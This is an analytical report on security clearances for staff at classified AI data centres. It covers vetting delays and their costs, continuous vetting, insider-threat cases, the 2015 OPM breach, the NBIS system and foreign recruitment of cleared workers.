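Simpler automation has already saved time after the investigation. A government service called eVetting approves uncomplicated cases without a manual review. The Performance Accountability Council reported that in 2025 the service made more than 102,000 favourable decisions for 34 agencies and saved an estimated 4.2 million days. That is about 41 days per case. A vendor's Top Secret applicants may not save as much time, since they tend to have longer files with more to review.

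### What lengthens it

**Hiring surges.** The council's supplementary report attributes part of the 2026 increase to the military and to agencies that were filling urgent jobs, hiring seasonal workers or raising the clearance level of existing posts. A cloud vendor can't influence these decisions, but its technicians wait in the same queue as the recruits. Several gigawatt clusters hiring at once would add little to the queue by comparison. Even 3,000 extra Top Secret applications a year would add only about 2 percent to DCSA's Top Secret workload and 0.3 percent to its total.

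When an automated check turns up a possible problem with someone who is already cleared, an investigator may have to look into it. These follow-ups tripled in a single quarter of 2026, and they need the same investigators as new applications.

**Government shutdowns.** The shutdown in late 2025 did not visibly lengthen the queue. Open cases fell from 162,000 to 109,000 in the same quarter. Agencies may have sent fewer requests while they were closed, and the council's next supplement links a later jump in preliminary decisions partly to the reopening. The shutdown could still have delayed people whose sponsoring offices were closed.

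Cases can also pile up at adjudication, the stage after investigation. Of the 12,000 contractor cases waiting for adjudicators in March 2026, 3,000 were for Top Secret clearances, according to NISPPAC's minutes. The official inventory counts only investigations, so it no longer included these people, though they still could not work. About 60 percent of a contractor's 243-day wait for a Top Secret clearance falls outside the investigation queue, which is the one officials report most prominently.

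### What delay costs

The clearest official estimate of what delays cost covers only the last stage, the approval and briefing for SCI access. Jeff Spinnanger of the Defense Department told NISPPAC that the Air Force pilot program, which cut the time for this stage by 60 to 80 percent, was recovering about $100 million a year in lost billable work. If the losses fell in proportion to the time, the delay had been costing $125 million to $167 million a year in the part of the Air Force that ran the pilot.

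The investigation fee is small by comparison. In recent years DCSA has charged government customers roughly $5,000 to $6,000 for a Top Secret investigation and a few hundred dollars for a Secret one. The government normally pays the fee for defence contractors' employees, so a vendor may not be charged.

A vendor with too few cleared people can also lose revenue, because it usually can't bill for an empty post or open a region it can't staff. Government agencies also run short of cleared people. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*, reported that the federal cybersecurity agency was trying to rebuild its workforce after cuts the year before. The agency can't put those prospective hires to work in their intended jobs until they are cleared.

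The Performance Accountability Council says that "many otherwise qualified candidates" have chosen not to work for the government because of the vetting process, but it gives no number. If one in five of a vendor's candidates withdrew during vetting and the rest were cleared, the vendor would have to make 375 offers to get 300 cleared people. Candidates with other good offers are probably the most likely to withdraw, and they are often the ones a vendor most wants to keep.

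The pay premium for cleared workers is hard to measure because they also differ from other workers in skill, experience and location. Employers also don't always pay more for a clearance. In its advertisements for power and cooling technicians, Amazon lowered the experience requirement for cleared applicants but didn't offer them higher pay. When firms bid for each other's cleared staff, they raise wages without increasing the number of cleared people.

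### A vendor hiring 300 people a year

Suppose a vendor hires 300 uncleared technicians a year, spread evenly, and each waits 243 days for a Top Secret clearance. Little's law gives the number waiting at any time:

300 ÷ 365 × 243 = about 200 people

The vendor could estimate the cost of the wait from the pay range that Amazon posted for its hardware technicians in Laurel, Maryland, which has a midpoint of about $95,000 a year. If the vendor pays new hires in full while they wait and gets no useful work from them, the wait costs $63,000 per hire and $19 million a year. Payroll taxes and benefits might add another 30 percent, bringing the total to nearly $25 million a year. Each extra day in the average wait adds about $78,000 a year in wages alone.

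Few vendors would leave 200 technicians idle. A large cloud company can put them to work in its ordinary data centres, where they also learn the equipment. If that work is worth half their pay, the annual cost falls to $9.5 million. A vendor can also offer a candidate the job but let them stay in their current one until the clearance arrives. It then pays no wages during the wait, but more candidates will probably drop out. A small contractor without commercial sites has to either pay idle staff or accept more dropouts.

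Suppose half of the 300 arrive already cleared. They still need the customer's approval, a briefing and perhaps a polygraph, so assume they wait 30 days. The other 150 wait 243 days. The number of people waiting drops from 200 to 112, and the annual wage bill falls from $19 million to $10.7 million.

The result depends heavily on the length of the wait. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) puts most Top Secret cases between 120 and 240 days on the old measure, but reports that many candidates wait six months to a year or longer. The next table changes only the time an uncleared hire waits.

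| Wait for an uncleared hire | Waiting, none cleared | Wages, none cleared | Waiting, half cleared | Wages, half cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 99 | $9.4 million | 62 | $5.9 million |
| 197 days (Secret average) | 162 | $15.4 million | 93 | $8.9 million |
| 243 days (Top Secret average) | 200 | $19.0 million | 112 | $10.7 million |
| 365 days | 300 | $28.5 million | 162 | $15.4 million |

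The last row is realistic for a customer that requires a polygraph, since the 243 days exclude that test and the SCI approval.

These figures also give an upper limit on what a cleared candidate is worth to the vendor. Someone who can start 213 days sooner saves it about $55,000 in idle wages, or $28,000 if the alternative was half-useful work. Any signing bonus smaller than the saving leaves the vendor better off. A $20,000 bonus for each of the 150 cleared hires would cost the vendor $3 million and still leave it more than $5 million better off than if it had hired nobody with a clearance.

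The country as a whole saves much less, because a contractor that loses cleared staff to the vendor and replaces them with uncleared people pays for the same wait.

Interim clearances save vendors money at Secret sites whose customers accept them. Thirteen agencies issued more than 144,000 favourable preliminary decisions in 2025, and people started work an estimated 132 days sooner on average, according to the Performance Accountability Council. At the same salary, starting that much sooner would save the vendor about $34,000 per hire. Overbaugh said DCSA would expand automated interim clearances for Secret jobs before fiscal 2028.

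### Opening a new site

Little's law applies to a hiring programme that has been running for a while, but a new one starts with nobody in the pipeline. If the vendor hires 25 people a month and each clearance takes eight months, nobody is cleared for the first eight months, and only about 100 of the 300 people hired in the first year have clearances by the end of it. The vendor therefore has to hire well before the opening date. It should also allow more than the average clearance time, because a large share of any group will take longer.

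The earlier central estimate was 540 cleared people for a gigawatt cluster whose customer requires clearances only in the inner zones. If the vendor hired all 540 without clearances and paid them while they waited 243 days to be cleared, the wages would come to $34 million.

That is a lot for a staffing budget but very little next to the cost of the machines. At an assumed $30,000 each, 550,000 chips cost $16.5 billion, or about $340 million a month over a four-year life. If a shortage of cleared staff left a tenth of the chips idle for one month, the vendor would lose as much as it would have spent on all 540 people for the eight months.

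A vendor in that position should be willing to hire early, pay people while they wait and offer large bonuses to those who are already cleared. Getting permission to start is harder, because the vendor can't sponsor anyone until it has a government customer and specific jobs that need clearances. If the customer signs the contract six months before the site is due to open, money won't make up for the lost time. The customer can help by approving the cleared posts as soon as construction begins, which would give the vendor a year or more to fill them.

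## Keeping staff cleared: from periodic reinvestigation to continuous vetting

A technician who gets a clearance at 25 may work in classified data centres for another 40 years, and new security concerns can arise in that time. The government used to check for them by reinvestigating every clearance holder at fixed intervals. It now relies mostly on automatic searches of official records. These searches have removed a lot of work from the investigation queue, but they have also created a new kind of delay, because an unresolved search result can stop a cleared engineer from changing jobs.

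### The old rule

The intervals between reinvestigations varied, although the old rule is usually summarized as every five years for Top Secret holders and every ten for Secret holders. GAO's *Personnel Vetting*, a December 2021 audit, explains that the 2012 federal standards set five years for both levels, but that the government delayed applying this to Secret holders. By 2017 the backlog was so long that officials had also lengthened the Top Secret interval. Jones's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, an account of the reform on a recruitment site, cites a 2017 government job aid that gave six years for Top Secret and ten for Secret.

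The same investigators handled reinvestigations and new applications. About 4.1 million people were eligible for a clearance in October 2018. If one million of them held Top Secret clearances, a five-year cycle for that group and a ten-year cycle for the rest would have produced 510,000 reinvestigations a year. That is nearly as many as the 569,000 Secret-level and Top Secret investigations that Overbaugh listed for fiscal 2025. A vendor's applications for new technicians therefore competed for investigators with the reinvestigations of its existing staff.

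The old system also left long gaps between investigations. Clearance holders had to report arrests, debts and foreign travel in the meantime, but many didn't. "Individuals forgot to report," an official named Kerben says in Federal News Network's *'Trusted Workforce 2.0' ushers in new era of personnel vetting*. Someone who ran into serious debt a year after a Top Secret investigation could keep working for four more years before anyone looked at their finances again.

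### How an alert works

Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform that began in 2018, replaces the fixed schedule of reinvestigations with continuous vetting. DCSA's *Continuous Vetting* lists seven kinds of record that the automatic checks cover: terrorism, criminal activity, foreign travel, financial activity, credit, public records, and the person's eligibility for a clearance. Some checks run daily and others monthly.

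Suppose police arrest a technician for drunk driving. The arrest goes into a criminal database, and the next check finds it and creates an alert. DCSA staff decide whether the alert is valid and worth pursuing. If it is, investigators gather the facts and adjudicators decide what to do. They may let the technician keep working, perhaps with steps to deal with the problem, or suspend or revoke the clearance.

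The first step can take a lot of work, because a database match may have nothing to do with the employee. CIA officials told GAO in 2021 that fewer than 1 percent of the alerts from one criminal-records check were relevant to their staff. They had closed only about a quarter of all the alerts they had received.

### Stages 1.25, 1.5 and 2.0

The government is introducing continuous vetting in stages, which it numbers like software versions.

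| Stage | Automatic checks | Information from the person's own agency | What happens to reinvestigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | Eligibility, terrorism, criminal activity | Used if available | Postponed |
| 1.5 | Those three, plus foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, credit and public records | Required, such as monitoring of computer use where appropriate | Enrolment counts as compliance |
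| 2.0 | Automatic checks, plus fieldwork at set times or after certain events | Expected to be required | Replaced |

Stage 1.5 came first, in February 2020. Many agencies couldn't meet its requirements, so in January 2021 the government added Stage 1.25 as an easier step. Stage 2.0 is meant to cover the whole federal workforce, including people in low-risk jobs who have no clearance.

The early stages were cheap. DCSA charged other agencies $42 per person a year for its 1.25 service in fiscal 2021 and 2022, or $210 over five years, while a single Top Secret investigation costs thousands of dollars. The fee doesn't cover following up alerts, which officials told GAO could take a personnel security officer about 20 hours a month.

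Cleared staff, including technicians, are now at stage 1.5, an interim version of continuous vetting. The Performance Accountability Council expects to move them to 2.0 in fiscal 2028, if DCSA's delayed new IT system is ready. In its report for April to June 2026, the council rated its progress on managing risk as "Poor" and blamed delays to improvements in continuous vetting.

### The end of the reinvestigation

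DCSA stopped offering its periodic reinvestigation products at the end of June 2026. The council mentions "a few limited exceptions" but doesn't list them. DCSA is still finishing reinvestigations that agencies had already ordered. According to the council's supplementary report, the few remaining national security reinvestigations are mainly used to resolve serious problems found through continuous vetting, until the new investigation products are available. Someone with a serious alert could therefore still face a full reinvestigation.

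Jones points out that a 1995 executive order still requires cleared employees to undergo periodic reinvestigation, but officials ruled in 2020 that enrolment in a suitable continuous vetting programme satisfies this requirement.

DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026), guidance dated 22 April, ends periodic reinvestigations for contractors' employees but requires them to complete a new questionnaire every five years, whatever their clearance level. Secret holders will therefore fill in the form more often than before. DCSA wants current addresses and other details because they make record checks more accurate and the person easier to find. A site with 540 cleared people, the earlier central estimate for a gigawatt cluster that requires clearances only in its inner zones, would submit about two forms a week.

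The guidance also shows that agencies do not yet accept one another's continuous vetting enrolments. If a technician comes from an intelligence agency's site and DCSA can't see the enrolment in its own database, DCSA asks for a new questionnaire.

### A growing pile of alerts

According to ClearanceJobs, DCSA told an industry meeting in September 2026 that about 984,000 industry employees were enrolled, roughly a quarter of everyone at stage 1.5. Jamison reported 948,000 from the same meeting, so one of the two reports may have swapped two digits.

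Alerts needing review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to over 100,000 in the third quarter of fiscal 2025, according to *Personnel Vetting*, GAO's February 2026 testimony to Congress (Czyz, 2026). They then seem to have fallen sharply. Jones measured the bars on an official chart that has no printed values and estimated about 125,000 alerts for July to September 2025, 50,000 for the next quarter and 53,000 for the one after. The council hasn't explained the drop.

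Investigative work increased, however, with open follow-up cases tripling from 9,000 to 27,000 in April to June 2026. By Jones's measurements, the extra 18,000 cases equal about a third of the new alerts in a typical recent quarter. The agency may have been sorting through the 2025 peak before passing the harder cases to investigators. The end of routine reinvestigations may also have moved some problems into this queue. Neither explanation has official support.

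Continuous vetting generates few actionable alerts at a single site. The Performance Accountability Council reported an average of 1.13 new actionable alerts a quarter for every 100 people enrolled. At that rate, 540 cleared people would generate about six alerts a quarter, or 24 a year. The rate for cleared staff may be higher, because the average includes people without clearances, whose records go through fewer checks.

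### Why an open alert can trap an engineer

An alert doesn't automatically stop an engineer from working. The engineer may stay in the same job for months while DCSA looks into it. But if the vendor wants to move the engineer to another site or contract, ClearanceJobs reports that an open issue can halt the process. The new customer has little reason to accept someone with an unresolved case, even if the cause is a debt the engineer has already paid.

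By Little's law, the average number of employees with an open alert equals the number of alerts per year multiplied by the average time, in years, that DCSA takes to resolve one. If the 540-person site gets 24 alerts a year and each takes 90 days to resolve, about six employees have an open alert at any time. If each takes a year, 24 do. DCSA hasn't published an average. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) reported an average review time of 13 days, but 92 percent of its alerts were low-risk, so that figure is a poor guide to how long difficult alerts take.

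At the September meeting, contractors wanted figures on the kinds of alert DCSA receives. They also wanted the processing times and the role for facility security officers that LaToya Coleman requested.

DCSA sometimes contacts the employee directly, and the security officer finds out later. There may be good reasons for this, since an alert can involve a divorce or a medical bill that is none of the employer's business. But the officer could help with some alerts, because they concern people who have changed employers or left cleared work, and DCSA has trouble finding them. DCSA said it would consider the request and was gathering more data on how it manages alerts.

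GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2025) estimated from a representative survey of contractors that 35 percent had at least some difficulty getting information about investigations of alerts.

### Does continuous vetting make sites safer?

Continuous vetting finds problems that nobody had reported. The official charts list alerts about matters the government already knew of separately, and the 1.13 per hundred counts only new, actionable alerts. Over a year that comes to about 4.5 alerts per hundred people. Under the old system, many of these problems would have stayed hidden until the next investigation.

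DCSA estimates that it now identifies problem behaviour three years earlier on average for high-risk positions and seven years earlier for moderate-risk ones. The three-year figure is about right for a six-year cycle, since a problem that starts at a random time would occur, on average, three years before the next investigation. The same reasoning gives five years for a ten-year cycle, so the seven-year estimate looks high. It could still be correct if problems tend to start soon after people are cleared, as they might among young military recruits, or if many reinvestigations were late.

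Inside Defense's 2021 report *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program* describes an alert about someone with ties to known or suspected terrorists. The alert led to an arrest eight years before that person's next scheduled reinvestigation.

It is much harder to tell how much safer this makes a classified site. An alert is only a reason to investigate, and the council's quarterly reports don't show how many alerts lead to someone losing a clearance. GAO first recommended in 2017 that ODNI develop measures of how well agencies' programmes performed, and in 2021 it criticised ODNI for never having assessed them. In its December 2025 audit, GAO also found that 86 percent of the continuous vetting statistics it checked were inaccurate or incomplete.

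In a GAO survey about the wider reform, an estimated 22 percent of contractors thought it had improved their ability to manage risk when bringing in new people, and 45 percent saw no change. About half of the federal agencies in a separate survey reported an improvement. Because the questions were about new arrivals, the answers are only indirect evidence about people who already work at a site.

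Espionage is the hardest test for continuous vetting because it is very rare. Biometric Update's *DHS's personnel vetting, clearance process still plagued by problems* counted ten people with Top Secret clearances who were arrested for or convicted of espionage between the start of 2023 and August 2024, but could not establish whether continuous vetting had flagged any of them. At 30,000 alerts a quarter, the system would have produced about 200,000 over that period. Even if all ten people had triggered an alert, only one alert in 20,000 would have concerned a spy, and a reviewer would have had to recognise it among alerts about unpaid bills and traffic offences.

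### Two insiders who worked in IT

Jack Teixeira maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He received a Top Secret clearance with SCI access in 2021 and began sharing classified information online in 2022. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, when he was 21. He pleaded guilty and is serving a 15-year sentence.

The old system would not have stopped him, because his next reinvestigation would have been due in 2026 at the earliest. Continuous vetting didn't stop him either. The Defense Department had announced that all its clearance holders were enrolled by late 2021, so the checks should have covered him throughout, but his offence wasn't the kind that shows up in a credit report or a court record. Prosecutors later described a suspension from high school over remarks about weapons, and the local police's refusal to give him a firearms permit.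 Both happened before he had a clearance, so it was the first investigation that needed to assess them.

His colleagues had much better information than the databases. The Air Force inspector general found in 2023 that supervisors had caught him looking at intelligence he didn't need for his job and had told him to stop. Several people knew enough to report him to security officials, but some deliberately didn't, partly because they feared an overreaction. The inspector general concluded that if any of them had reported him, the leaks would probably have ended several months earlier.

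One finding applies directly to data centres. Teixeira's unit had a three-person night crew, whose main job was to keep the air conditioning running and answer the phones. Crew members sometimes worked alone for hours in a room full of classified systems. A technician on the night shift at a classified AI cluster could easily be left alone in the same way.

Nathan Laatsch, an IT specialist who joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 2019, worked in the division that looks for insider threats. In May 2025 the FBI arrested him, and the Justice Department accused him of trying to pass classified information to a friendly foreign government. According to the charges, he had written that he disagreed with the values of the Trump administration.

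Record checks would have had even less to find in this case. A political disagreement doesn't show up in financial or criminal databases, and the charges didn't describe a history of debt or crime. If he was first cleared around 2019, a five-year reinvestigation would have come in about 2024, before the alleged offer, and would probably have found nothing. The FBI began its investigation in March 2025 after a tip about the offer.

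Continuous vetting is still useful despite both cases, but it is better suited to people whose lives are visibly going wrong, such as an employee whose gambling debts might make them open to a bribe. For someone like Teixeira, the more useful part of stage 1.5 is the requirement that agencies use their own information, including monitoring of what people do on classified computers. How well that works depends on the agency and the site, and on whether anyone acts on the results.

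### What a site manager still has to do

Cleared employees must still report foreign contacts, arrests, money troubles and other specified events themselves, and their company must report damaging information it learns about them. Heather Green, then a DCSA official, told the Department of War's news service in 2021 that the agency would "prefer to have already known about the incident" before an alert arrived. She added that people who report a concern early will most likely get some help with it.

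Employees may not believe this, and Teixeira's colleagues evidently didn't trust the process. A manager can explain what usually happens after a report and point out that 98 percent of applications and reinvestigations end favourably. It also helps to let people report a colleague's odd behaviour without going through the shift supervisor, who may be that colleague's friend or short of staff.

A two-person rule is the main protection against someone who already has a clearance and a good record. In the server halls, it means nobody is alone with the machines. The earlier estimate was that this would take 78 employees for eight buildings, most of whom the site would need anyway for repairs. The two have to stay together, since a crew of three in Teixeira's unit gave no protection when its members split up. For administrators, the rule can mean that a second engineer approves any action that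 affects the model's weights or the access controls. That engineer has to understand the action, or the site will repeat the mistake Microsoft made with its digital escorts. Approval may require waking someone at night, so the on-call rota needs two names for each system.

When somebody leaves, the site should cancel their badge and accounts and change any codes they know before the end of their last day. If 15 percent of the 540 cleared people leave each year, there will be 81 departures, or about three every two weeks. The vendor will usually know when its own staff leave, but the site can more easily miss the departure of an equipment maker's engineer who visits twice a year. The contract should therefore require suppliers to report departures the same day, and someone at the site should check the access list against suppliers' staff lists every month. The site should follow the same steps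 for people who transfer to another of the vendor's sites, because they keep their clearance but no longer have a reason to enter the old site.

The site also needs people to cover for suspended employees. There are no public figures on how often continuous vetting leads to a suspension, so the next table uses guesses for a site with 540 cleared people and 24 alerts a year.

| Case | Alerts that lead to suspension | Length of suspension | People suspended at any time |
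|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1 in 10 | 6 months | About 1 |
| Severe | 1 in 4 | 1 year | About 6 |

Even six people is only about 1 percent of the cleared staff, and a large team of hall technicians could cover their shifts with overtime. But a team of four storage administrators could not absorb the loss of one member, because the other three would have to cover every night and weekend until a replacement arrived, which would take eight months or more for someone newly sponsored.

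The contractor rules forbid the manager from getting extra people cleared just to keep them in reserve, so the spare people have to hold real jobs that need the clearance. The simplest way is to put a few more engineers on the day shift, give them upgrades and testing to do, and train each of them to take over a second job. The customer has to agree to those posts when it approves the staffing plan, because by the time of the first suspension it will be too late to start a new clearance.

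## Protecting the records of cleared staff: the 2015 OPM breach

Every security clearance produces a file on a person's debts, relatives, foreign contacts and past mistakes. In 2014 and early 2015, intruders copied millions of these files from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which then ran most clearance investigations. A vendor that staffs a classified site creates further sensitive records about the same people, including the list of who may enter.

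### How the thefts happened

The fullest public account is the House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), which the committee's Republican staff wrote after a year-long investigation. Elijah Cummings, the committee's senior Democrat, declined to support it, partly because he thought it neglected the security of contractors.

The House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016) begins with the earliest known intrusion, in July 2012. Nobody noticed that intrusion until 2015, and Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) explains that the full losses since 2012 may never be known.

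In March 2014 a government computer emergency team warned OPM that somebody was taking data out of its network. OPM decided to watch the intruder to learn more. During that time the intruder copied manuals and other documents about the systems that held background investigations.

On 7 May a second intruder logged in with an account that belonged to KeyPoint, a contractor that did much of the fieldwork for background investigations. FCW's *The OPM breach details you haven't seen* (2015) quotes an official timeline that lists the "method of credential acquisition" as "unknown". OPM didn't notice the login. According to Krebs on Security (2016), a news site about computer crime, OPM was busy with the first intruder, who was getting close to the background files. OPM expelled that intruder on 27 May and believed it had solved the problem, but the second intruder still had access.

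| What the intruders took | When | How much |
|---|---|---|
| Manuals and documents about OPM's systems | Spring 2014 | Not fully known |
| Background investigation records | July–August 2014 | 21.5 million people |
| Personnel files | December 2014 | 4.2 million people |
| Fingerprints | Around 26 March 2015 | 5.6 million people |

The personnel files were in an Interior Department data centre, which the intruder reached through OPM's network. Keeping them in a different building did not protect them because the two networks were connected.

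On 15 April 2015, after an alert from one of its security contractors, OPM reported suspicious traffic to a web address registered under the name Steve Rogers, Captain America's real name. The background files had been stolen about eight months earlier. OPM announced the theft of the personnel files on 4 June. It had established by 20 May that the background files had also been stolen, but it did not tell the public until 9 July, 50 days later.

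The committee accused OPM of misleading the public about the damage and making false statements to Congress. FedSmith's *New Report Details the Extent of Damage Done by OPM Data Breaches* (2016) reports that OPM first described the 2014 and 2015 breaches as unconnected, and that the committee singled out Donna Seymour, the agency's technology chief, who had left in February 2016. OPM's director, Katherine Archuleta, resigned in July 2015, the day after the announcement about the background files, as CIO Dive reported at the time.

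### The warnings

OPM's inspector general had reported serious weaknesses in its computer security every year since 2007. In *OPM: Data Breach*, Esser (2015), the inspector general's head of audits, testified that 11 of OPM's 47 major systems were running without a valid authorisation, the formal assessment that a system meets security standards. Two of the 11 hosted more than 65 percent of the systems OPM operated itself, and another two belonged to the office in charge of background investigations. The auditors recommended that the director consider shutting down the unauthorised systems, but OPM did not shut down any of them.

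A system without an authorisation hasn't completed the required check, but it may still be secure. The auditors' finding on logins is more closely tied to the theft. Federal rules had required a smart card as well as a password for every system since the start of fiscal 2012. By the end of fiscal 2014, more than 95 percent of OPM's workstations required the card to join the network, but none of its 47 major applications did. OPM also had no accurate list of its servers and databases.

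The committee concluded that a second login check for remote users would have stopped the intruder from getting back in. ODNI's *Cyber Aware Case Study* reaches the same conclusion. It is convincing in the case of the intruder who used KeyPoint's account, because a stolen password alone would no longer have been enough. The committee's headline finding that the breach "was preventable" is a little stronger than its detailed finding that better security could have delayed, reduced or "potentially prevented" the theft. The detailed finding is better supported, because investigators never fully established how the attackers first got in.

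### Exactly what was in the files

OPM's *Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) reports that the background investigation databases contained the Social Security numbers of 19.7 million people who had applied for an investigation and 1.8 million who hadn't, mostly applicants' spouses and partners. Some files included investigators' notes from interviews. The intruders also took the usernames and passwords that applicants had used to fill in their forms. Anyone who had undergone a government background investigation since 2000 was very likely affected.

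The personnel files were less revealing and contained names, birth dates, home addresses and Social Security numbers for current and former federal employees. The two groups overlapped by 3.6 million people, according to IAPP's *21.5 million breached in second OPM hack*, so the thefts affected 22.1 million in all.

The stolen investigation files contained applicants' own answers about their mental health and finances, though OPM found no evidence that the intruders had reached separate health, payroll or retirement records.

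Schumach (2015), in *Statement by OPM Press Secretary Sam Schumach on Background Investigations Incident*, raised the count of people with stolen fingerprints from 1.1 million to 5.6 million after officials found more prints in archived records. He said that experts saw limited potential for misusing the fingerprints at the time but thought technology might change this.

### Why a spy would want the questionnaire

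Foreign intelligence officers most want to read the answers that worry adjudicators. If a technician admits to gambling debts, an officer who reads that admission learns whom to approach and what to offer.

Most applicants have no embarrassing secrets, but their forms are still useful. A stranger who knows where someone studied, who their bosses were and where they have travelled can write them a convincing message. The forms also name relatives and contacts abroad, whom a foreign government may be able to question or threaten.

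A foreign intelligence service can also learn from a missing file. The CIA investigated its own applicants, so its officers weren't necessarily in OPM's databases. A supposed diplomat at an American embassy who had no OPM file might therefore be a spy. Stolen fingerprints could also expose an officer who travels under a false name, and fingerprints can't be changed.

In the ODNI case study, former CIA director Michael Hayden expects China to benefit from the stolen files until the people in them "age off". Someone who was 25 in 2014 is now 37 and could hold cleared jobs into the 2050s.

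### Who did it

US officials quickly pointed to China. CBS News reported that the House committee thought the hacking group Deep Panda was probably behind the intrusions discovered in April 2015, though the committee didn't examine the attackers' identity in much detail. The committee had better evidence that the two intruders were connected, since they attacked the same target at about the same time with similarly sophisticated methods. In 2020 Attorney General William Barr attributed the theft to China when he announced charges over a different breach.

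China denied responsibility. In December 2015 its state news agency, Xinhua, reported that an investigation had found the breach was a criminal case, not a state-sponsored attack. The choice of target makes ordinary crime less likely, because thieves who want Social Security numbers to sell have little use for manuals about a background investigation system. But most of the technical evidence that would show who was responsible is still secret.

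### Documented harm and suspected harm

The clearest cost of the breach is what the government spent on protecting victims. OPM first offered them up to three years of identity protection, and Congress extended this to ten. According to Government Executive's *10 years after OPM data breach, identity protection benefits for affected feds* (2026), OPM signed one contract worth $340 million and another worth up to $416 million. The House Oversight Committee also describes an earlier $20 million contract for the people in the personnel files. The three contracts total up to $776 million, or about $35 per victim.

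Coverage has been expiring ten years after each person enrolled, and OPM planned to end the programme in September 2026. OPM decided against an extension because the service was expensive and victims had made few claims in recent years. Nextgov/FCW (2026) reported in August that Senator Mark Warner and Delegate Eleanor Holmes Norton planned a bill to keep the programme alive. Credit monitoring was always poorly suited to this breach because it can detect a loan in a victim's name but cannot detect a foreign intelligence officer studying the victim's relatives.

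Victims got much less from the courts. A 2022 settlement set aside $63 million to pay $700 to $10,000 to each person who could prove that they had spent money or lost paid time because of the breach. Government Executive's *Feds claims just 7% of available funds from OPM breach settlement* (2025) reports that more than 27,000 people filed claims but only about 5,000 were paid. They shared $4.8 million, and the rest went back to the Treasury. The settlement didn't pay for a lasting risk of blackmail or recruitment, so the low total doesn't show that the breach did little damage.

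The breach also disrupted hiring. The shutdown of the application system, announced on 29 June 2015 according to eWeek's *OPM Admits Breach Had Wider Reach*, added to the clearance backlog. The Defense Department later took over the computer systems and the investigations.

Evidence of other harm is weaker:

- **Spies withdrawn.** Krebs on Security cites a September 2015 Washington Post report that the CIA had pulled a number of officers out of the Beijing embassy because of the breach. This is a plausible precaution, but it doesn't show that China had identified any of them.
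- **Identity fraud.** The D.C. Circuit's *In re: U.S. Office of Personnel Management Data Security Breach Litigation* (2019) summarises victims' complaints about false tax returns and new credit accounts in their names. The appeals court had to accept these allegations as true at that stage of the case. It did not find that the breach had caused the fraud.
- **Recruitment or blackmail.** This is the harm that officials feared most, and no public case shows that a foreign service used an OPM file to recruit someone.
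- **False clearances.** An intelligence source asked Krebs on Security whether intruders who could copy the records might also have changed them to clear their own agents. Nobody has published evidence that they did.

A successful recruitment would probably stay secret, so the lack of public cases is only weak reassurance.

### NBIS, the system meant to replace the old ones

The Defense Department began work in 2016 on the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), a new computer system for the whole vetting process, from application to decision. It planned to finish in 2019. After missing that date, it promised to deliver the first full set of functions by the end of fiscal 2023 and retire the old systems a year later. It missed those dates too, and DCSA paused the programme in early 2024.

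David Cattler, then DCSA's director, told Congress that summer, "We're eight and a half years into a three-year program." The Cipher Brief's *A Background Check Logjam Is a National Security Problem* reports his estimate that the agency had spent $1.345 billion on a $700 million programme. Agencies and companies could use NBIS only for the first step, the online application.

After the pause, the department gave up on building everything from scratch. It is now moving the records to cloud-based systems and rewriting the old software. GAO told Congress in February 2026 that the projected bill through fiscal 2031 included:

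| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Developing NBIS, to fiscal 2024 | About $1.1 billion |
| Keeping the old systems running, to fiscal 2024 | About $1.3 billion |
| Modernising and running the systems, fiscal 2025–2031 | $2.2 billion |
| Total | $4.6 billion |

More than a quarter of the total went to maintaining the old systems while the department tried to replace them, so the total is higher than the price of NBIS, though people sometimes quote it as such.

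GAO judged the new cost estimate reliable, unlike the previous one, but was less satisfied with the schedule, which has DCSA finishing development by the end of fiscal 2027. DCSA had not identified which tasks would delay the whole project if they ran late, or analysed how likely such delays were. Programme officials replied that they develop the software in short steps and that a fixed chain of tasks would misrepresent their work. Many software developers share this view, but the programme's record supports GAO's criticism. At least 46 percent of the NBIS milestones in the government's reform plan slipped between April 2025 and January 2026.

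The delay also affects security. DCSA took ownership of OPM's old vetting systems in 2020, but they still run on OPM's network. In June 2024 GAO found that DCSA had used an obsolete version of federal guidance to choose the protections for six systems, some new and some old. GAO issued another report on the systems' cybersecurity in December 2025, with restricted distribution. More than 13,000 companies and other organisations outside government depend on NBIS, and a cloud vendor can't send its applicants' forms anywhere else.

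OPM's more recent problem with personnel records involved people the agency had let in itself. FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026) describes an October ruling about staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting group. The judge found that OPM had no credible reason to give about 20 of them access to systems with records on tens of millions of current, former and would-be federal workers. She hasn't decided on a remedy. The ruling doesn't suggest that a foreign government obtained the data, but it shows that strong login checks don't help if managers approve access for people who don't need it.

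### How recruiters find cleared workers now

Foreign recruiters can find cleared workers without stealing a database, because many cleared workers advertise their clearances to employers. On 3 June 2026 the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning about such recruitment. The South China Morning Post's *US and ‘Five Eyes’ allies warn of LinkedIn China spying threat* (2026) lists the FBI and Britain's MI5 among the agencies that accused Chinese spies of using professional networking sites to recruit people with access to classified information. AEI's *China’s LinkedIn Espionage Is Only Getting More Advanced* (2026) calls the joint warning unprecedented.

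A week later, US authorities seized websites that they linked to China. Prosecutors claimed that fake consulting companies had persuaded US officials to sell sensitive government information, according to *China used websites to target security-clearance holders, officials say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *LinkedIn Is The Latest Target For China's Spies, According To Federal Agencies* (Roepel, 2026) describes another version of the scheme, in which recruiters advertise nonexistent jobs and use the interviews to draw out nonpublic information.

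Such approaches sometimes work. In September 2025 a US court sentenced Michael Schena, a State Department employee with a Top Secret clearance, to four years in prison. He had sold classified information to people he met online, whom prosecutors suspected of working for the Chinese government.

A data centre technician is an easy target for a false job offer. Cloud vendors and their competitors send cleared technicians unsolicited offers of higher pay, so a message from an unknown recruiter doesn't look strange. The vendors' job advertisements also reveal the town, the trade and the clearance, and a search of networking profiles for that town and trade would turn up many names.

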